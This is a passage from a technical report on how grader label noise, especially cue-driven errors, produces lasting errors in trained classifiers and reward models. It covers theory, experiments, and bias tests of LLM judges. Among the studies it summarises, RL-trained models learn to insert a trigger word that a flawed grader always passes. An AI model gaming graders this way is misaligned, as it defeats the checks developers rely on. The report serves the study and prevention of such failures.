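| 60% | 5% | Below 0 | Accepts every answer |

The second row has the highest combined error rate for right and wrong answers, but its threshold is correct because the two rates are equal.

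As long as both rates are below one half, the model misjudges only answers whose quality is uncertain. Accepting an answer that should be rejected adds 1 − 2p expected errors, where p is the answer's clean posterior. At a threshold of 0.31 this is at most 0.38 per answer, and the model still rejects answers that are clearly wrong. But if α(x) exceeds one half, the threshold is negative, and the model accepts even answers that are certain to be wrong. It rejects even answers that are certain to be right if β(x) exceeds one half, because the threshold is then above 1.

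As with class-conditional noise, moving the cut-off on the noisy posterior to (1 + α(x) − β(x))/2 corrects the shift. But this value differs between items, so the designer needs the flip rates for each kind of item. Zhu, Zhang and Ren estimate these rates from a small set of items that have both a noisy label and an expert's label. They then use the cut-offs to relabel a much larger noisy set, leaving out items too close to the cut-off to label reliably.

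### A permanent error in the grading example

In the grading example, the false-pass rate is 5% for answers without the line "checked by an expert" and 90% for answers with it. We again assume that the model's input includes enough of each answer to determine whether the answer is right, and that the model can detect the line.

| Answer | Number | Clean posterior | Noisy posterior | Learned verdict |
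|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, without the line | 400 | 1 | 0.95 | Pass |
| Right, with the line | 100 | 1 | 0.98 | Pass |
| Wrong, without the line | 400 | 0 | 0.05 | Fail |
| Wrong, with the line | 100 | 0 | 0.90 | Pass |

The best classifier for the noisy labels passes all 100 wrong answers that contain the line, out of 1,000 answers in total, so its error rate on true labels is 10%. More labels from the same grader only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise. A symmetric grader with the same overall error rate of 13.2% does no lasting harm, because it fails most wrong answers that contain the line. The same is true of a class-conditional grader with the same average false-pass and false-fail rates.

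Training does not move the model away from this rule, because the rule disagrees with the grader on only 20 + 2 + 20 + 10 = 52 of the 1,000 answers, whereas a perfect classifier disagrees on 132. On new answers judged by the same grader, the flawed classifier would therefore appear 94.8% accurate and the perfect one 86.8% accurate.

The damage depends on whether the line misleads the grader more than half the time. If the false-pass rate with the line were 45% instead of 90%, the best classifier would reject all the wrong answers and make no errors. At 55%, it would accept all 100 that contain the line. Predicted probabilities change more gradually. At a false-pass rate of 45%, a model trained with cross-entropy scores wrong answers 0.45 with the line and 0.05 without it.

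The overall error rate therefore only loosely limits the permanent error. On clear-cut items, the grader must err at least half the time to reverse the usual verdict, so the share of items with a reversed verdict can be at most twice the overall error rate. For a rate of 13.2%, the permanent error can range from zero, if the errors are random, to 26.4%, if the grader errs about half the time on one group of items and never on the rest.

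### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues, in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, turn this item-by-item comparison into a measure. The relative signal strength of an item describes how decisively the noisy posterior favours the truly best label, compared with the clean posterior. With two labels, it is

(q(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2), or zero if this ratio is negative

The ratio is negative if p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, so that the wrong verdict is more common among the noisy labels. If p is exactly one half, the strength is infinite by convention because both verdicts are equally good.

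In the grading example, the strength is 0.90 for answers without the line, 0.96 for right answers with it and zero for wrong answers with it. Under the symmetric grader, it is 0.736 for every answer. The cue-driven grader's labels are more informative than the symmetric grader's for nine tenths of the answers and misleading for the remaining tenth. In the harmless case that Menon and colleagues analyse, the strength is 1 − 2ε(x), which is always positive.

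With more than two labels, the measure compares the best label with each alternative. It divides the best label's lead in the noisy posterior by its lead in the clean posterior and takes the smallest ratio. If the true label is certain and the observed labels are 60% correct, 30% one wrong label and 10% another, the smallest ratio is (0.6 − 0.3) / 1 = 0.3.

General measures of the distance between two distributions may not reflect what matters for a verdict. Zhu and colleagues give an example with three labels whose true probabilities are 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. One set of noisy probabilities is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and another is 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The second set is closer to the truth by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. But its relative signal strength is slightly lower, at 0.67 compared with 0.69, because its best label leads the closest rival by a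 smaller margin.

### Lower and upper bounds on the error

Relative signal strength links a model's error on noisy labels to its error on true ones. For any classifier and any positive number κ, Zhu and colleagues prove that

excess error on true labels ≤ (share of items with strength κ or less) + (1/κ) · (excess error on noisy labels)

The first term covers the worst case on items with weak signals, where the model may be wrong every time. On all other items, departing from the best verdict raises the noisy error by more than κ times as much as it raises the true error, so a low noisy error there guarantees a low true error. In the grading example with κ = 0.8, a classifier that is two percentage points above the lowest possible noisy error has an excess error of at most 10% + 2.5% = 12.5% on true labels.

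The upper bound on training follows from this inequality. Suppose a share w of the items have strength κ or less, and the designer ignores the noise and simply picks the model that disagrees with the fewest labels. Provided the model family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels, the expected excess error is at most

w + a term proportional to (1/κ) · √(V/n), up to logarithmic factors

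Here n is the number of labels and V is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two classes. The second term shrinks as n grows, but w does not.

The lower bound applies to every possible training method that sees only noisy labels. For any such method, Zhu and colleagues show that there is some problem with a weak-signal share of at most w on which the expected excess error is at least

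((K − 1)/K) · w + a term proportional to (1/κ) · √(1/n)

where K is the number of classes. The first term is irreducible, since n does not appear in it. With two classes it is w/2, or 5% for a share of 10%.

The first terms of the two bounds, w and w/2, differ because the lower bound allows for a method that can identify the items with weak signals. Such a method could guess at random on those items and be right half the time. Training that ignores the noise can't identify them and may get all of them wrong, as in the grading example.

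Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring the noise is nearly optimal in the worst case, meaning that no method can guarantee a much better result over the whole class of problems. Another method may do better on a particular problem, and even the optimal guarantee may be poor. The bounds are also loose for realistic amounts of data. With two classes, V = 10, κ = 0.9 and a million labels, the second term in the detailed version of the upper bound is still about 16 percentage points. The theorems are more useful for identifying which errors eventually disappear than for predicting how soon they will.

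A further theorem separates weak signals from reversed ones. Items with strength just above zero slow training, but the model learns them given enough labels. If such items become rare fast enough as strength approaches zero, the irreducible term in the upper bound is exactly the share of items with zero strength. The rest of the error shrinks more slowly than in the simpler bound. For example, if the share of items below strength κ grows in proportion to κ, halving the remaining error takes about 16 times as many labels, rather than four times as many.

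### Two worlds with identical labels

The lower bound rests on the fact that different truths can produce the same labels. Take the 100 answers in the grading example that contain the line and have the features of wrong answers. The grader passes 90% of them, and there are two possible explanations:

- In the first world, all of these answers are wrong, and the line misleads the grader into passing 90 of them.
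- In the second world, 90 of them really are right, perhaps because experts did check them, and the grader judges every one correctly.

The answers have the same features and pass at the same rate in both worlds, so a training method receives the same data and produces the same model. Passing all of these answers causes 100 errors in the first world and 10 unavoidable errors in the second. Failing them all causes no errors in the first world and 90 in the second.

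Mixing the two verdicts does not solve the problem. If a method passes each answer with probability r, the expected number of avoidable errors per 1,000 answers is 100r in the first world and 80(1 − r) in the second. The larger of these is smallest at r = 4/9, where both are about 44, so no method can guarantee fewer than 44 in both worlds. Zhu and colleagues' proof uses an extreme version in which one kind of item always receives the same noisy label, whatever its true label. The best possible guarantee is then the one random guessing gives, which in this example is 50 avoidable errors per 1,000 answers.

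More labels cannot distinguish the two worlds, because they only confirm the 90% pass rate. Expert checks of answers that contain the line could distinguish them. A designer who knows that anyone can type the line could also rule out the second world by assumption.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) uses a similar construction with smaller error rates. Some items are certainly right, some certainly wrong, and some uncertain. Suppose the two flip rates add up to at most 0.3 for any item. In one world, each uncertain item has a 59% chance of being right, and the grader fails 15% of the right ones. In the other, each has a 41% chance of being right, and the grader passes 15% of the wrong ones. Half of the uncertain items pass in both worlds, although the best verdict for them is a pass in the first and a fail in the second.

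Designers estimate class-conditional flip rates for loss correction from items that are certainly right or wrong. In this construction, those estimates apply only to the certain items and give no information about the flip rates of the uncertain ones.

Im and Grigas state their bounds in terms of ρ, an upper limit on α(x) + β(x) that holds for every item. The worst-case excess error is at least ρ/16 for any number of labels and any training method. Training that ignores the noise has a worst-case excess error of at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes as the number of labels grows. Like Zhu and colleagues, they conclude that ignoring the noise is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor, and that noisy labels alone are not enough without further assumptions.

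Their bounds are much less precise for a given grader, because ρ reflects only the highest flip rates, not how many items have them. In the grading example, ρ is 0.92, so the upper bound is 276%, which rules nothing out. For the symmetric grader with a 13.2% error rate, ρ is 0.264 and the upper bound is 79%, although the permanent error is zero. Zhu and colleagues' bound has an irreducible term of 10% in the first case and zero in the second, matching the actual result in both.

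### Conditions for immunity

A problem is immune to label noise if the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true labels. Zhu and colleagues prove two theorems on exactly when this happens.

The first covers clear-cut problems, where an item's features always determine its true label. Such a problem is immune if and only if every item is more likely to receive its true label than any particular wrong one. With two labels, this means α(x) and β(x) must both be below one half for every item, but can otherwise take any values. A grader with rates of 30% and 5% does no lasting harm on clear-cut answers, but the grader in the example does, because its false-pass rate is 90% for answers with the line.

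According to the second theorem, immunity holds for every possible clean posterior if and only if, for each item, the true label is the most likely one and errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels. The flip rate may still differ between items. With two labels, the condition is α(x) = β(x) < 1/2, which is the harmless case of Menon and colleagues. Their condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient if the designer knows nothing about the clean posterior.

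An answer with an even chance of being right passes exactly half the time only if the false-pass and false-fail rates are equal. If the false-pass rate is higher, an answer slightly more likely to be wrong than right passes more than half the time.

With ten classes and symmetric noise, immunity lasts until 90% of labels are wrong, the same limit as for symmetric losses. Zhu and colleagues tested this limit on MNIST by changing training labels at random. A small network's test accuracy was 99.0% with no wrong labels, 97.4% with 60% wrong, and 84.9% with 85% wrong. With 90% wrong, it fell to 9.1%, about the same as random guessing.

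### Human errors on CIFAR-10

Real item-dependent errors can be frequent without reversing many verdicts. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the photographs in CIFAR-10. The paper's hypothesis tests indicate that the human errors depend on image features and differ substantially from synthetic class-conditional noise. Three people labelled each image, and the "Worst" version of the dataset uses a wrong label wherever at least one of them gave one. In that version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong.

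Zhu and colleagues estimated the relative signal strength of these labels. They trained two linear classifiers, one on the clean labels and one on the "Worst" labels, and used their predicted probabilities to estimate the clean and noisy posteriors. Both classifiers used features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabeled images. They conjecture from the results that at most 4% of the images have zero signal strength.

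In principle, the share could have been far higher. A clear-cut image has zero strength only if some wrong label is at least as common for such images as the true one, so at least half of their labels must be wrong. With 40% of all labels wrong, up to 80% of the images could meet this condition. The error rate in the grading example is only a third as high, but a larger share of verdicts are reversed because most of the errors fall on one small group of answers.

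Test accuracy is consistent with the conjecture. The linear classifier reached 99.3% with clean labels and 95.7% with the "Worst" labels. But the accuracies are not independent evidence, because the same training method produced both them and the estimate. The estimate also depends on how well a linear model of DINOv2 features approximates the two posteriors. On CIFAR-100N, which has ten times as many classes, human errors reduced accuracy more, from 92.9% to 83.2%.

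In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added synthetic item-dependent noise to CIFAR-10 and again trained a linear classifier on DINOv2 features without any correction.

| Wrong labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 74.7% |

The classifier lost about one percentage point between 10% and 30% noise, and more than 23 points between 30% and 50%. The theory predicts this pattern if few images have mostly wrong labels at lower noise rates and many do as the rate approaches one half.

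A network that memorises its training labels can still lose accuracy when only a small share of verdicts are reversed. Zhu and colleagues compared training a linear classifier on fixed features from a smaller version of DINOv2 with further training of the whole network. Training the whole network raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels, but lowered it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the "Worst" labels.

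## How a cue becomes a pattern the model can learn

A grader often sees different information from the model trained on its verdicts. A grading page may show the author's name or a badge, while the training set keeps only the question and the answer. The model then learns from the grader's error rate given the features in the model's input, averaged over the features that only the grader sees. The same grading errors can therefore mislead one model but not another, depending on which features each model's input includes.

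### What the model sees

Let v stand for the features in the model's input and h for the features that only the grader sees. For wrong answers with features v, the false-pass rate that affects the model is

ᾱ(v) = Σ_h P(h | v, y = 0) · α(v, h)

Each hidden feature counts in proportion to how common it is among those answers. The false-fail rate β̄(v) is the same kind of average over right answers. On clear-cut answers, the model makes a permanent error only where one of these averages exceeds one half. Three versions of the grading example use the same grader but give different averages.

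In the first version, the line "checked by an expert" is part of the answer. The model sees the line, so it doesn't have to average over answers with and without it. Wrong answers with the line pass 90% of the time, so the model learns to pass them.

In the second case, the grading page attaches the line to a random fifth of the answers, and the training set leaves it out. Wrong answers now pass at the grader's average rate of 22%, whatever features the model uses, and right ones pass 95.6% of the time. The grader still makes 132 errors per 1,000 answers, and the line still causes most of them. But the training set is the one a class-conditional grader would produce, and the learned classifier is perfect. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a policy can learn to exploit or avoid only errors that depend on some property of its answers. The policy cannot learn to trigger the line here because the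 line appears only on the grader's screen.

In the third version, the line is again only on the grading page, but it appears mostly on answers about tax. If a share s of the wrong tax answers carry it, their pass rate is

0.05 × (1 − s) + 0.90 × s = 0.05 + 0.85s

This exceeds one half when s is above 0.45/0.85, or about 53%. Suppose 20% of all answers are about tax, and the line appears on 80% of these and 5% of the rest. The line is as common overall as before, and the grader's average error rates are unchanged. Wrong tax answers pass 73% of the time, so the model learns to pass all of them, including the 20% that the grader saw without the line. Wrong answers on other topics pass about 9% of the time, so the model learns to fail them, even where the grader saw the line.

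A model may also be unable to use a feature that is in its input. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that a model that fits a linear rule to fixed features by least squares inherits only the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the trained model's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The theory covers only learners that are linear in the labels, which excludes fine-tuning a whole network.

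### How much a cue helps to predict labels

Cross-entropy training rewards a model for predicting the observed labels, so the benefit of using a cue is the improvement in those predictions. If a group of answers passes with probability q, even a model that knows q exactly has an average cross-entropy of

H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂ (1 − q)

bits per label. (With natural logarithms, as in earlier formulas, the figures are 0.69 times as large.) Call the substance of an answer s, here simply whether it is right, and the cue c. The learnable part of the cue's effect is the mutual information between the label and the cue given the substance:

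I(ỹ; c | s) = H(ỹ | s) − H(ỹ | s, c)

A model that ignores the line can at best predict a 22% pass rate for wrong answers, which gives an average loss of 0.76 bits per label. A model that uses the line predicts 5% or 90%, which reduces the average loss to 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.32 bits.

| Answers | Cost without the cue | Cost with the cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.76 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.44 bits |
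| Right | 0.26 bits | 0.26 bits | 0.003 bits |
| All | 0.51 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.22 bits |

Learning the cue therefore lowers cross-entropy by 0.22 bits per label, and almost all of that reduction comes from wrong answers. For a symmetric grader with the same 13.2% error rate, cross-entropy is 0.56 bits per label whether or not the model uses the line.

A visible feature that is correlated with a hidden cue provides part of the gain. In the tax version, knowing the topic saves 0.12 bits per label.

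| Where the line appears | Feature the model can use | Gain per label | Permanent errors per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the answer | The line | 0.22 bits | 100 |
| On the grading page, at random | None | 0 | 0 |
| On the grading page, mostly for tax | The topic | 0.12 bits | 100 |

The information measures how strongly training favours the pattern, not the damage, which is the same in the first and last rows.

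### One rule or many exceptions

One short rule, "pass any answer that contains the line", fits most of the errors that follow the line. Random flips have no such rule, so a model can fit them only as a list of exceptions. Specifying which 132 of 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 560 bits, and for 10,000 labels at the same error rate it takes about 5,600. The rule stays the same length as the number of labels grows, but using it saves 220 bits with 1,000 labels and 2,200 with 10,000. Unlike the list, the rule also applies to new answers.

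Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights a little for each label. Of the 100 labels on wrong answers with the line, 90 push the weights that respond to it towards a pass, and 10 push them towards a fail. For weights that respond to a general feature, correct labels outnumber random flips, so the flips rarely determine which way those weights move.

Krestnikov (2026) tested a similar contrast in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, relative to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

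With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, and no smaller model preferred the correct solution either. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scored about 5 points above 50% when the choice of error was unpredictable, but about 7 points below 50% when they could learn to predict it from the problem.

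These results support the distinction between patterned and unpatterned errors, but they do not establish that description length explains it. If it did, models should reject a false rule more firmly when it contains more constants. Krestnikov varied the number of constants from 1 to 64, and the score did not rise. Models with fewer than 86 million parameters also showed no preference for correct solutions over random errors.

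### Experiments at equal error rates

The most direct test holds the share of wrong labels fixed and changes only which items receive them. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) ran this test with simulated annotators in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*. They trained a pool of "rater models" on about half of an image data set with correct labels, then had those models label the other half. For each image, they kept the label from one randomly chosen rater model. They also made a second set of labels by flipping correct labels at random until the error rate was the same. They trained the same network on each set and tested it on correct labels.

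| Data set | Classes | Wrong labels | Accuracy with random flips | Accuracy with rater-model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon (tissue scans) | 2 | 23% | 81.6% | 75.7% |
| Cats vs Dogs | 2 | 20% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 43% | 29.9% | 46.7% |

With two classes, the rater models' errors did more harm than random flips, though the gap was within the variation between runs at the lowest error rates and for Cats vs Dogs at 29%. With 100 classes, random flips did far more harm. Gu and colleagues explain that rater models mislabel ambiguous images. With two classes, this corrupts the labels of the images closest to the boundary between the classes. With 100, a rater model usually confuses similar classes, such as two mammals, whereas a random flip can label a mammal as a vehicle.

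The CIFAR-100 result is consistent with the theory of random flips. At 43% noise, the true label is still far more common than any single wrong one, so a classifier with unlimited data would lose no accuracy. The low accuracy comes from limited data and memorisation. Gu and colleagues' comparison therefore mixes errors that more data would remove with errors that would remain. The errors in the comparison also depend on how hard an image is to judge, not on an irrelevant cue.

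Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, used artificial data with known class probabilities for every item. A small network tolerated random label flips up to a high threshold. Concentrating the flips on the clearest items, far from any boundary between classes, instead created a new boundary where none should be, and accuracy fell substantially with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong.

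*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies what a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, and its appendix includes the language-model experiments that most closely match the grading example. In the first, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computed for science questions. The weak supervisor used only some of these features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes. It learned them and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but the errors were random flips, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. The researchers also added random flips to the labels of one weak supervisor. The student then performed about as well as that supervisor had before the extra flips, so it had learned the patterned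 errors but not the random ones.

The next experiment fine-tuned whole language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate. One set had wrong labels on the longest prompts, and another had them on random prompts. The models quickly learned the errors tied to prompt length. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training, because the models learned the correct labels without learning the wrong ones.

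In a last experiment, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak model's opinion, "correct" or "incorrect", so the student could match its training labels by copying one word. With ordinary training, the student closed about 20% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels on the original prompts, and 0.2% with the added sentence. This cue is more extreme than the line in the grading example because it reveals every training label.

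Newer experiments mostly agree, but few of them isolate an irrelevant cue. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a language model that chooses among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. With correct labels, it was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 20% of the labels with randomly chosen wrong options reduced accuracy by 3.4 points. The reduction was 7.4 points when each replaced label was instead swapped for an easily confused option, always the same one for a given correct label. That is about as much as accuracy fell when the training set was cut from 2,818 correctly labelled rows to 455.

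Both kinds of noise are class-conditional, so enough data should remove the damage, but the signal is weaker when the errors for a class all go to the same wrong label. With twelve options, the true label leads the next most common one by 78 percentage points when the errors are spread across the wrong labels, and by 60 when they go to one. Each figure comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also chose which labels to pair by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the difference.

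*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) traces errors from a labeller to a model trained to find names in text. A large language model labelled the training data for a smaller one. When the smaller model missed a name or marked only part of it, the labeller had also made an error at the same place in about 80% of cases, compared with 55% when the smaller model assigned a name to the wrong category. The study did not include a comparison with random errors, and some of the overlap may come from passages that are hard for both models.

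In medical imaging, *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) reports that systematic errors in heart outlines harmed a model more than random errors did, although the model was robust to one systematic type, incomplete outlines.

A systematic error that shifts all ratings alike does not behave like a cue. It favours no feature of an answer, so the model has no false pattern to learn. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that such a shift in the training ratings had almost no effect on reward models, while random errors gradually reduced their accuracy.

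### Decisions and scores

A cue can change the model's score even when it is too weak to change the verdict. If the line raised the false-pass rate only to 45%, using it would still lower the cross-entropy loss by about 0.07 bits per label, so training would favour learning it. The model's log-odds of a pass, ln(q/(1 − q)), would be −2.94 for wrong answers without the line and −0.20 for those with it.

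In the original example, the line also raises the pass rate of right answers, from 95% to 98%, so the model accepts them with or without the line but scores those with it higher. A system that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a right answer with the line over an equally good one without it.

Reward models are vulnerable to cue-driven errors because developers use their scores to rank answers. Suppose annotators choose the answer with a cue in 60% of pairs that are otherwise equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cue then adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points to an answer's score. An answer that is otherwise one point better still ranks above a rival with the cue, but its probability of being chosen falls from 73% to 64%. If it is better by less than 0.41 points, the reward model ranks the worse answer first. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*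 (2026) makes this argument about raters' state when they judge. If that state consistently pushes their choices towards certain wording, a reward model may learn to score that wording higher.

Random errors also change scores more than decisions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on 160,800 pairs of answers after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of them. Swapping about 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping about 33% halved it in a model with 2 billion. In the smaller model, swapping 10% of the pairs reduced the share of pairs ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points.

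The formula for symmetric noise explains this. If annotators prefer one answer with 95% probability, the score gap is 2.94. Swapping 16.3% of labels lowers the probability to 80% and the gap to 1.41, but the preferred answer still scores higher.

It also mattered which pairs had the errors. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality, the reward model learned almost nothing useful, and 40% of its preferences differed from those of a model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% with the clearest difference changed only 23% of preferences. Oyen and colleagues found the reverse, with errors on the clearest items doing the most harm, so no one kind of error is the most harmful for every task.

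### Hiding and randomising cues

A designer can hide a cue from the grader or from the trained model. Removing the line before grading prevents the errors it causes. If the grader then treats every answer like those that never had the line, its error rate falls from 13.2% to 5%. Removing the line only from the training data leaves the wrong labels in place, but the model can no longer connect them with the line. This works only if nothing else in the input is correlated with the line. If most wrong answers with the line also share a heading, the model can learn the heading instead, just as it learned the topic in the tax version.

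Randomising where a cue appears removes its correlation with other features. If the grading page showed the line on a random fifth of answers instead of mostly on tax answers, wrong answers would pass 22% of the time on every topic, and the model would learn to fail those answers. Randomising doesn't help if the line remains in the model's input, because the labels still depend on it.

Answer order is a cue that designers can easily randomise. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% of the time when it comes second. If answers from a new system always come first, the judge will prefer them in 60% of evenly matched pairs, and a reward model will learn to score that system's style 0.41 points too high. If the order is random, the better answer wins 80% of the time whichever system wrote it. Because the reward model scores each answer separately,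 without information about their order, the remaining errors act as symmetric noise of 20%.

Khan and Misri use both methods. They shuffle the order of the options during training, and they screen their labels with a second pass. In that pass, a language model chooses an option without being shown the intended answer, and they keep the row only if its choice matches that answer. Hiding the intended answer stops the second pass from just confirming it, but, as they point out, the check can't remove an error that both passes make.

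Cues inside the answer, such as tone and length, are much harder to remove than a line about an expert, which a designer can delete without changing the rest. Shortening an answer may remove a necessary step, and rewriting it in a neutral tone may remove a justified warning, so the edited answer may deserve a different verdict. Length and tone can also be evidence of quality. A complete answer, for example, is often longer than an incomplete one. Wu found a correlation of 0.16 between score and length even in a reward model trained on the original preferences, but that figure doesn't show how much of the link is bias and how much reflects better answers. The correlation rose to 0.29 when he swapped 30% of the pairs at random. He attributes the rise to the model relying more on surface features as the evidence about quality weakened.

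Such cues also appear together with other features. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models by reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with a grader that passed any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it in front of mostly correct reasoning. When it was "python", they inserted the word and also began to write Python-like code, followed by an arbitrary number as the code's output. Deleting "python" from those answers would leave the code and the wrong result.

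## Testing whether grading errors are random or follow cues

Before hiding or randomising a cue, a designer needs to know whether the grader responds to it. The tester can find out by changing the cue, keeping everything else fixed and counting how many verdicts change. Some graders change their verdicts even when the input stays the same, so the tester first has to measure how often this happens. The error rate can't replace this test, because the cue-driven, class-conditional and symmetric graders in the grading example all make 132 errors per 1,000 answers.

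### Repeat, then swap

The tester first sends the grader the same input twice. The share of verdicts that differ is the chance rate. The tester then changes only the cue, for instance by adding the line "checked by an expert", and again counts the verdicts that differ from the original ones. The excess is the difference between the two shares:

excess = (share of verdicts that change with the cue) − (share that change on an identical repeat)

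Suppose the graders in the grading example draw new random errors each time they see an answer. Adding the line to answers that lack it then gives these results.

| Grader and answers | Change on a repeat | Change with the line | Excess per 100 | Shift in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-driven, wrong answers | 9.5% | 86.0% | 76.5 | +85 points |
| Cue-driven, right answers | 9.5% | 6.8% | −2.7 | +3 points |
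| Symmetric, all answers | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0 | 0 |

The symmetric grader gives conflicting grades to identical inputs more than twice as often, but its errors do no lasting harm. The excess for right answers is slightly negative because the grader passes them more reliably when the line is present.

The last column gives the direction of the effect. The excess counts changes in both directions, and the shift subtracts the changes in one direction from those in the other. A cue that turns ten passes into fails and ten fails into passes can have a large excess but has no shift.

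The excess can understate the effect of a cue. If chance changes 10 verdicts in 100 and the cue changes 20, about 2 verdicts change twice and end up where they started. The tester then sees 26 changes and an excess of 16. Lukassen and colleagues prove that the excess never overstates the effect, as long as chance changes verdicts as often with the cue as on a repeat.

Repeats reveal only errors that vary between runs. A grader that gives an answer the same verdict every time can still misgrade answers that have nothing in common, and those errors affect a model trained on them much as random flips do. Swaps test only the cues that the tester thought of.

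### Twelve tests on fifteen judges

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues applied this method to two kinds of judge. Eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Seven were language models that write a short explanation and then a verdict. Of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o date from 2024 or earlier, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B are from 2026.

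Each judge compared pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Each judge ran on 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. Nine of the tests come from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judges' biases, and Lukassen and colleagues added three.

An excess counts as a bias only if its whole 95% interval lies above 5 changed verdicts per 100. Statistical significance alone is too weak a standard, because even a few changes are significant for a judge that never changes its verdict by chance. Of 88 combinations of a decision model and a test, 81 had a significant excess, but only 43 met this stricter standard. In the table, each range runs from the least to the most affected judge, and the number of biased judges follows the range.

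| Test | Change to the prompt | Decision models: excess per 100, biased | 2026 language models: excess per 100, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Emotional tone in one answer | 24 to 39, 8 of 8 | 29 to 38, 5 of 5 |
| Authority (on better) | Invented citation in the better answer | 8 to 38, 7 | 26 to 35, 5 |
| Authority | Invented citation in the worse answer | 8 to 18, 7 | 9 to 32, 3 |
| Verbosity (on better) | Padding in the better answer | 2 to 14, 3 | 10 to 19, 5 |
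| Verbosity | Padding in the worse answer | 0 to 10, 1 | 0 to 3, 0 |
| Bandwagon | Claim that 60–90% of people prefer the worse answer | 3 to 27, 5 | 1 to 6, 0 |
| Position | Reversed order of the answers | 8 to 24, 8 | 1 to 6, 0 |
| Compassion fade | Name of a strong model on the worse answer, a weak one on the better | 2 to 21, 3 | 1 to 6, 0 |
| Distraction | Note on what one assistant likes to eat | 1 to 6, 0 | 1 to 7, 1 |
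| Diversity | Note on one assistant's identity, such as "refugee" | 2 to 9, 1 | 0 to 2, 0 |
| Neutral note | Note that one assistant is a software engineer | 2 to 5, 0 | −1 to 2, 0 |
| Fallacy oversight | Broken reasoning in the better answer | 1 to 12, 1 | 2 to 10, 1 |

In the last test the verdict should change, so the figures count flaws that the judge overlooked.

Averaged over the twelve tests, the median 2026 language model has an excess of 9.7 per 100, compared with 11.5 for the median decision model, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of the 9.7 comes from tone, citations and padding, and in seven of the tests no 2026 language model exceeds 7. The median 2026 language model counts as biased in six tests with a margin of 2 per 100, and in three with a margin of 10.

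Tests with few items have wide intervals. When the worse answer contains a citation, GPT-6.1 Sol's excess is 32, with an interval from 25 to 40. Qwen3.8-27B's excess is 12, but its interval is 4 to 19, so it doesn't count as a bias.

The median decision model looks more robust as a judge than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests when robustness is measured by the raw share of changed verdicts. Subtracting the chance rate reduces this to three tests, because most decision models almost never change a verdict by chance.

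Some cue effects have shrunk over time. Reversing the order of the answers gave an excess of 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the 2026 language models. Others can return when developers adapt a model. A claimed majority gave an excess of 6 for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 for Perplexity Decider and Clef, two decision models built on it.

### Cues that reverse the usual verdict

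These effects do not always go in the expected direction. GPT-3.5 Turbo favours answers with citations and padding, but the 2026 language models mark them down. A cue that counts against an answer leads to errors only when it is on the better answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which the median judge chose the better answer.

| Cue | Decision models: no cue, on worse, on better | 2026 language models: no cue, on worse, on better |
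|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 99%, 100%, 42% | 97%, 99%, 30% |
| Invented citation | 66%, 81%, 41% | 67%, 89%, 31% |
| Padding | 99%, 99%, 94% | 97%, 98%, 85% |

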